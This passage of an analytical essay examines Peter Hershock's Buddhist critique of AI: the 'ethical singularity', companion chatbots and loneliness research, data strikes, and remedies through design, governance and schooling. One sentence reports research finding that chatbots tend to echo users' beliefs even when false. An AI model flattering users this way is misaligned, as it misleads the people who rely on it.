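Hershock fears that this process could reach a point of no return, which he calls the ethical singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. At Hershock's singularity, the importance of evaluating our values becomes infinite. He describes ethics as "the art of human course correction", by which people judge their aims as well as pursue them. In the working paper, he says people's ability and commitment to do this together would collapse at the ethical singularity,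 when they would most need to change course.

He compares their position to that of light inside a black hole, which cannot get out. The point of no return in a black hole is the event horizon, a boundary some way out from the singularity itself. According to general relativity, a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. This makes the analogy more apt, because people might also pass the point of no return while everything seemed to be going well. But gravity guarantees that light stays inside, and nothing comparable holds a society in place. For the loss to be irreversible, all of these would have to be true:

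- Services meet people's wants so reliably, or replace them so quickly, that nothing in ordinary life makes people reconsider what they want.
- Almost everyone takes part, including each new generation.
- People can neither leave the system nor change it from within.
- Nobody can relearn the lost abilities, whether from books or from the few who kept them.

Hershock's working paper addresses the first three. It describes a future in which the satisfaction of desires has become "perfectly automated", although any service is unlikely to be perfect. He concedes that participation is "not total", but thinks this matters little because the attention economy is part of an "expository society", Bernard Harcourt's term for one in which people readily expose their lives online. That might explain why the pressure reaches almost everyone, but even a small minority who kept the habit of questioning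 their aims could help others recover it.

Hershock distinguishes between giving up a tool and leaving a technology. A woman can give up her smartphone, which is a tool, but she can't easily leave the technology, because her bank, her employer and her child's school all assume that she has a smartphone. This is a good point about individuals, but societies have more options. People in Seoul could not opt out of living in a city full of cars, yet in the early 2000s the city tore down an elevated motorway through its centre and restored the stream underneath.

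Hershock's comparison with muscles weakens his argument about relearning, since wasted muscles usually grow back with exercise. Buddhist training also depends on the idea that people with poor attention can improve it. His argument therefore supports the claim that the decline gets harder to reverse the longer it goes on, but not that it eventually becomes irreversible.

He doesn't say how to measure how close that point is, and his estimate of the time left has not shrunk. At Harvard in 2020, he expected the transformation to take perhaps 10 or 20 years. *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), a published conversation, puts the ethical singularity 10 to 20 years away. In January 2025, he still expected the risks of AI to become reality in one or two decades.

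### From attention to attachment

Viv deals with florists and restaurants on a person's behalf, while a companion chatbot can replace the person they would have had dinner with. In his April 2026 Georgetown essay, Hershock writes that the attention economy "is morphing into an attachment economy".

He doesn't explain how the two economies differ, but the difference may lie in how companies charge. A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. A chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee may cost the company more the longer people talk, but the company loses the whole fee when someone cancels, so it has a reason to make a product that people would miss. The name also suits Hershock's Buddhism, which traditionally teaches that craving leads to clinging, often translated as "attachment".

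Companions could also make the cul-de-sac more comfortable. A friend who has heard the same complaints about a boss for three months may say it is time to look for another job, or may want to talk about her own troubles. A chatbot can keep sympathizing for years and needs nothing in return. Designers could make it push back, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which chatbots tended to echo users' beliefs even when they were false.

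Hershock writes that roughly a third of young American adults turn to AI for help with their personal lives, while one in four use chatbots as friends and one in ten as a girlfriend or boyfriend. He lists the top three uses of generative AI worldwide as companionship and therapy, organizing life, and finding purpose. He names no source for any of these claims in the text. The worldwide list matches the top of a ranking that Marc Zao-Sanders published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. Zao-Sanders based his ranking largely on posts in online forums, which are a poor guide to how much time people spend on each use.

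The origin of the American figures is unclear, but other surveys also find that such uses are common. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered it a friend. Hershock's one in four could still be right, since he is writing only about young adults. Nearly half of Europeans aged 11 to 25 have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). But 68% also said such things were easy to discuss with friends, so many of them may be using chatbots as well as talking to people.

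### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Hershock also writes that people who use chatbots more often and for longer tend to be lonelier, to socialize less, and to show more emotional dependence and problematic use. His source is probably the paper by Fang and colleagues, since his sentence closely follows its abstract. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

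People used the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. They were randomly assigned to these versions, so the design caused the differences, though part of the reason may be that listening to a reply takes longer than reading it. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice ended up only about 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than those with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. That adjusted comparison is not purely experimental, because the voices themselves affected the time spent.

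The link Hershock cites is a correlation. Participants decided for themselves whether to talk to the chatbot for longer, and those who did ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a woman whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more because she is lonely, and she would probably have been lonely without it.

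Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about deep attachment, because most participants had never used a companion chatbot and average use was just over five minutes a day.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study with a control group. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than the control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the chatbot can't account for the whole decline. A week is also too short to show whether people who get relief this way stop looking for company elsewhere.

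The largest of these surveys, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported the results in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI or AI makes them lonelier. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so few had replaced all their friends with AI.

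Another Gallup result fits Hershock's argument better. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet only strong in-person friendships were associated with less frequent loneliness. This is also a correlation, but it is what one would expect if scrolling relieves loneliness temporarily without addressing its cause.

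That would also make people's own reports a poor guide to the long-term effect of chatbots. In Verasight's survey of 496 Americans, *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% said chatbots had made no difference to how lonely they felt, 10% said chatbots had helped, 5% said chatbots had made things worse, and 40% had never talked to one.

### The distant worry that came closer

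Hershock thought all this should concern people more than superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities. At Harvard in 2020, he said the best estimates put it "maybe 50 years out, 200 years out, 1,000 years out", but that nobody knew. He considered precautions prudent, but called the widespread effort to align AI with human values "misplaced cogency", a good response to the wrong concern.

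Fifty years, the low end of his range, now looks like a long estimate. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the leading AI companies use them for a growing share of their own research. This progress doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive, but superintelligence can no longer be set aside as a problem for later generations.

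Hershock's order of priorities depends on the old estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. He expected the ethical singularity ten to twenty years from 2022, between 2032 and 2042, and "long before" any superintelligence. But superintelligence could plausibly arrive by 2042. If it might, making sure that AI systems do what people intend is also urgent, and he was wrong to call it a response to the wrong concern.

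The rest of his argument about assistants doesn't depend on the estimate. People can lose skills to a navigation app that is far from superintelligent, and the Turkish students did worse after using GPT-4, which is now far out of date. More capable systems make the worry more serious because people can hand over more to them. If the assistant never books the wrong restaurant, for example, the son no longer needs to keep track of what his mother likes in order to catch its mistakes.

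The two dangers may also make each other worse. People who have handed over research and planning for years will find it harder to notice when an AI system has stopped doing what they want, and harder to manage without it if they do notice.

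## Hershock's remedies and the replies to them

Engineers would remove one of those dangers if they made AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hershock thinks the other would remain and might get worse, because people's intentions conflict. Most of his remedies are therefore changes for people and institutions to make.

### Why alignment is not enough

Hershock's "alignment predicament" can arise in a single household, for example when a divorcing couple each ask an AI assistant to get them the best possible terms over the house and the children. A reply that once took a solicitor a week now arrives the same evening and contests every point in the last letter. Both assistants follow their instructions perfectly, yet the couple can fight harder and for longer than they could have on their own.

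The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay informed by Hershock's scholarship, makes the argument in general terms. Technologies carry out human values on a larger scale, so they tend to enlarge the conflicts among those values. AI goes further because it learns what people want and gets better at delivering it. It will make these conflicts worse unless designers deliberately build it to help people resolve them. The essay compares the engineers' focus on accidents and misuse to the slogan "guns don't kill, people do", which directs attention to whoever pulls the trigger and away from what guns do to a society.

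"By default" is too strong. The couple's assistants might also discover within an hour that she mainly wants the house and he mainly wants the summers with the children. More capable help makes a conflict worse when the two sides' aims really are opposed, but often makes it easier to settle when they aren't. Some evidence on feeds supports Hershock. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what each user asked for, users saw fewer tweets from political opponents.

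Hershock also distrusts human values. He told Richard in 2022 that humans have committed genocide out of deeply held beliefs, and he called AI that embodies human values "a profoundly frightening prospect". He prefers the word "humane". In the AI & Faith interview he warned against building any one era's morality into technology, citing Buddhism's history of treating women as subordinate to men.

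Alignment researchers already know this, and some have worked on conflicting values for two decades. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agreed. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the task is to find principles for AI that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about values. Hershock defines the alignment problem as making systems "deliver what designers and users want", which is unfair because it describes only part of the field.

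Hershock still disagrees with both proposals. Gabriel looks for fair terms among people as they are, and Yudkowsky would have a machine work out what better people would want. Hershock thinks people have to become better through their own effort, and that today's systems are making them worse. Even if he is right, people who had resolved their conflicts would still need machines that did as they intended. The Buddhism & AI Initiative accepts this and asks for work on predicaments as well as safety.

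### Training attention and going without

The effort starts with attention, because a person who can't hold a question in mind can't examine their own values. Hershock recommends attentive mastery (the stable, trained concentration that Buddhists call *samādhi*), generosity, moral clarity, patience, effort and wisdom. He treats these six "perfections" as directions in which a person can always go further.

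Training could change the data loop, at least for the person who does it. Suppose the man who kept replying to angry posts about cycle lanes learns to notice his irritation and scroll on. If his chance of replying falls from 2% to 0.1%, the angry post's score drops from 0.56 to about 0.05, well below the garden photo's. But nobody else's feed changes much, and the software will keep searching for something else that provokes him.

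Training also takes time and favourable conditions. Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, points out that Buddhists thought the untrained mind was weak long before phones existed. The *Dhammapada*, an early collection of verses, calls it "trembling" and "fickle". Buddhaghosa, who wrote a manual of Buddhist practice in the fifth century, listed the faults that make a monastery unfit for meditation, including too many chores, poor food, lodging or medicine, and a lack of good friends and learned elders. A single mother who works nights might face most of the same problems.

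Fortney concludes that people have a right to strengthen their attention. This right protects them from interference and entitles them to the support that makes strengthening possible, much as the right to education requires a society to provide schools. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski had already defended rights to direct one's attention as one pleases and to be free from distractions that others impose. Fortney replies that those rights do little for someone whose mind wanders on its own.

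That seems correct, but it doesn't settle how much support anyone owes. People would also benefit greatly from being fit, but that is a better reason to build parks than to give everyone a personal trainer. Fortney sets a high standard, since he thinks maintaining people's present attention isn't enough. His argument about interference is stronger. If an app makes people worse at controlling their attention, it wrongs them whether or not the state also owes them meditation lessons. Fortney leaves open whether TikTok or Instagram has violated anyone's rights.

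Hershock's other personal remedy is "digital fasting", or staying offline for a while. During a fast, the company can't show the person advertisements or record new responses. But it keeps the old records, and the person comes back to the same list of followed accounts. That list is probably why switching off X's algorithm did not undo its influence. Hershock doesn't recommend permanent abstinence. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock*, he discusses the problems with both "digital asceticism" and "digital hedonism", in keeping with the Buddha's middle way between indulgence and self-punishment.

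### How large would a data strike have to be?

Hershock told AI & Faith that personal solutions alone can't fix a systemic problem, and that people should also act collectively, for example through "data strikes". He argued that AI systems can't improve without people's data, so people have political leverage if they withhold it together. He gave no numbers, but a simple model shows roughly what a strike could do.

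In many machine-learning systems, prediction error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

error = c × n^(−0.2)

Here n is the number of records and c is a constant. The exponent, −0.2, is only illustrative, since it varies between systems. Suppose all users are equally active, and a share s of them keep using a platform but stop it from recording what they do. The company then has (1 − s) × n records, and its error is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−0.2).

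| Share of users on strike | Records left | Rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 97% | 3% | about 100% |

A company could easily withstand a strike by a tenth of its users, and nearly all of them would have to join to double its error. With an exponent of −0.5, a strike by half the users would raise the error by 41%, but a strike by a tenth would raise it by only 5%.

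Old data weakens the strike further. If the company already holds four years of records and half its users strike throughout the fifth year, it ends up with 4.5 years' worth instead of 5. It has lost a tenth of its data, so the error again rises by only 2%. This assumes that old records are as useful as new ones, which is closer to the truth for a language model learning grammar than for a feed ranking this morning's posts. If only the latest year's records were useful, the same strike would raise the error by 15%. Strikers could also ask the company to delete their old records, although models it has already trained would keep what they had learned.

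Machine-made data matters more for assistants than for feeds. A model can get better at mathematics or programming by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, so Hershock's premise is false in those fields. Data on what will hold a teenager's attention this week is harder to generate. A company could simulate teenagers, but a simulation built from last year's records would miss any changes in their tastes since then.

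Strikers have more leverage if they log off completely. If all users are equally valuable and a tenth of them leave, a company funded by advertising immediately loses about a tenth of its revenue, along with the data those users produce. On these figures, users are much harder to replace as consumers than as producers of training data. A small group can also have a disproportionate effect. If a tenth of users write half the posts, everyone else has less reason to visit once that tenth stops posting.

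But logging off also hurts the striker more. A mother whose child's school organizes everything in one group chat would miss the notice about a school trip, and her absence alone would make no difference to the company. Labour unions address this by organizing workers, paying them while they are on strike and telling the employer what would end it. Hershock has called for users to "demand change" without setting out terms that a company could accept or refuse.

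### What designers could do

The 2025 essay comes closest to a list of terms. Hershock wants relations between people and technology that:

- support intelligent human practices, instead of supplementing them and eventually supplanting them;
- foster concentration rather than distraction;
- promote the pursuit of both freedom-of-attention and freedom-of-intention;
- provide surroundings in which people can cultivate virtuosity through effort.

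Companies would have to act on this remedy, and it would change the central step of the loop, where engineers decide what the software should maximize. The first aim on the list, supporting a practice, is fairly usable, and the tutor in the Turkish experiment that gave hints instead of answers is a good example. "Concentration" is vaguer. Twitter counted lingering on a post for two minutes as engagement, and by that measure a man who can't stop watching videos until 2 a.m. is concentrating. A better test might be to ask him the next day whether he had meant to watch for that long. The makers of almost any product could probably claim that it supports virtuosity.

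The larger obstacle is money, since a feed that let people finish and leave would show them fewer advertisements. In the AI & Faith interview, Hershock accepts that much of the blame for existing feeds can go to companies and governments, but he stresses users' willing participation. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Condition for Kamma*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Buddhist Ethics, Indrajith Karunanayaka puts more weight on the people who build the systems. He agrees that AI has no intentions and so isn't a moral agent, but he sees it as a supporting condition for what people do, one that shapes their habits and choices over time. He also thinks chatbots encourage users to respond as though a speaker's intention lay behind the text, even when they know there is no conscious mind behind it. He uses the idea of preparatory action from the Vinaya, the Buddhist monastic code, to argue that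 engineers have a specific responsibility for building systems that shape their users' future intentions.

Both men can be right, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, but their emphases lead to different plans. An engineer who lowers the weight on replies changes every user's feed, while a user who stops replying mainly changes their own. The engineer also knows what the weight is, and most users have never heard of it. If the aim is to find who can do the most with the least effort, Karunanayaka has the better starting point. But employers can overrule or replace engineers, so his argument should apply to executives too.

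### Data governance and schools

Governments could act on all the companies at once, through the data governance that Hershock calls for in the 2021 book. Buddhists elsewhere have begun to address policymakers directly. The Nan Tien Institute's *Buddhist Data Principles* (2026), an Australian submission to a United Nations working group, recommends ethical guardrails for data governance and algorithms that optimize for collective well-being. It also proposes combining less screen time with new approaches to digital literacy.

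Rules of this kind could limit what companies record, what they train on, or what goals their rankings serve. Limits on recording mainly protect privacy, so addressing Hershock's worry about craving would require rules about ranking. Those are harder to write, since officials would have to define well-being. His own account of the "arranged marriages" between companies and states gives another reason for doubt, because a government that benefits from surveillance has little incentive to end it.

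The loop would change more slowly in schools, as children grew up better able to direct their attention. Hershock wants them to learn to be present through meditation, prayer or other means. When Richard suggested that schools should teach young people what to do, Hershock called this presumptuous. He pointed out that past generations would have told the next one to burn fossil fuels and to educate women for domestic life. He would rather give students the resources to work out what to do as conditions change. He distinguishes looking up information on a phone from the hard work of making knowledge one's own.

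His model is the Buddha, who adapted his teaching to each learner and had no universal curriculum. Schools with thirty children to a class can't easily follow that example. Companies that sell AI tutors do promise this kind of individual response, but the Turkish results suggest that the tutors' value depends on whether they make the student do the work. Richard has tried meditation at the start of his university classes and found that the discussions of ethics became more profound. This is a teacher's impression with no comparison class, but it would be easy to test.

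### An ecosystem of ethics

Many governments and companies have published principles for AI, often in the hope of a common global standard. Hershock thinks a single standard would be a mistake, because every ethical system has blind spots. He was already calling for an "ethical ecosystem" in the 2020 journal paper, meaning many religious and secular traditions that correct and contribute to one another.

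The idea depends on Hershock's distinction between variety and diversity. Variety is the number of different kinds present, which is high in a zoo. Diversity is the degree to which differences contribute to shared flourishing, as they do among the species in a healthy forest. In his terms, the members of a diverse community differ *for* each other as well as *from* each other.

Bluesky shows how this could apply to the data loop and how it could go wrong. Its users can choose among feeds that other people have built, so a Buddhist group, a mosque and a trade union could each rank posts by its own values. If members read only their own group's feed, the result would be a zoo. It would become an ecosystem only if the groups learned from one another, for example if the union adopted the mosque's way of handling quarrels.

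Hershock's standard of shared flourishing is itself an ethical principle that he applies to everyone. Someone has to decide whether a tradition that keeps girls out of school is contributing a valuable difference. His partial answer is that people should differ for others "in ways that they deem valuable", and the girls may not value this difference. But that test amounts to a minimum standard for every tradition, which is much of what supporters of a global code want. A short common code is also compatible with many traditions. According to the philosopher Jacques Maritain, people with opposed beliefs could agree on the list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as long as nobody asked them why.

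### The 2025 manifesto

*Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025) is a manifesto with 58 authors, including Hershock, Fortney and Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher who published a Buddhist ethics of AI in 2020 and reviewed Hershock's book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* in 2022. In an endorsement for the publisher, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh recommended the book to readers "ready to improvise". Endorsements are advertising, and Hershock's co-authors share his general approach, so this support isn't much of an independent test of his views.

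The manifesto calls present regulation "merely defensive" and gives as an example a European Parliament resolution of December 2023 on addictive design. The resolution asks for attention-seeking features to be off by default, and for awareness campaigns and self-control strategies. Bombaerts and colleagues call such measures indispensable, but object that lawmakers share the attention economy's ideal, in which each person gets the life they choose with as little effort as possible. They argue that lawmakers criticize companies only for failing to deliver this ideal and never question the ideal itself.

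They propose an "ecology of attending" in its place. People would treat attention as a practice bound up with their bodies, communities and moral outlook, rather than as a resource that companies extract or individuals own, and would direct it toward relieving suffering. The authors ask how technology could help people to see themselves as living in relation to others, to notice the moral framework they already follow, and to attend better to suffering. Their answer to these questions is that "we do not really know".

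They deserve credit for saying so, but it weakens the complaint about defensive measures. Turning off autoplay by default has an immediate effect. People who disagree about what life is for can also support it, including those who would spend the time saved watching football. A law designed to turn citizens' attention toward suffering would require the state to decide what deserves attention, and Hershock himself warns that states use these systems to produce desirable citizens. The positive ideal seems safer with schools, temples and designers that people can walk away from.

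### Too vague and too demanding?

When Richard asked Hershock what comes next, he mentioned data governance and education and then said that it "will have to be improvised". Hershock has a principled defence against the charge of vagueness. If AI is a predicament rather than a problem, nobody can define in advance what would count as solving it, and anyone who drew up a detailed plan would be treating it as a problem.

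This means he doesn't have to describe the final result, but he should still propose a next step. Improvising musicians usually agree on a key and a tempo, and they can hear when something isn't working. A platform could improvise in the same way by removing the weight its ranking gives to replies for a million randomly chosen users, then asking them six months later how they were spending their evenings. Without such trials, any company can say it supports human flourishing without changing anything.

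Hershock answers the charge that he asks too much of individuals by saying they shouldn't have to act alone. In the 2025 essay he cites the Zen master Dōgen, who said people can clear the path to liberation only "shoulder-to-shoulder". But working together also takes commitment, and Hershock says the chances of improvising wisely depend on how deeply people commit to attentive mastery. If the attention economy weakens attention as much as he fears, the people who most need the remedy are the least able to take it up. *Attention as Practice* (2023), by Bombaerts and others, says the tensions between comfort and effort and between individualism and collectivism still need work.

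One solution is to begin with changes that require very little attention from most people. A head teacher who keeps phones out of lessons changes the school day for 800 children without any of them having to master anything first. Hershock might worry that the children would learn only to obey a rule. But Buddhaghosa also wanted chores, food and company sorted out before he expected anyone to concentrate.
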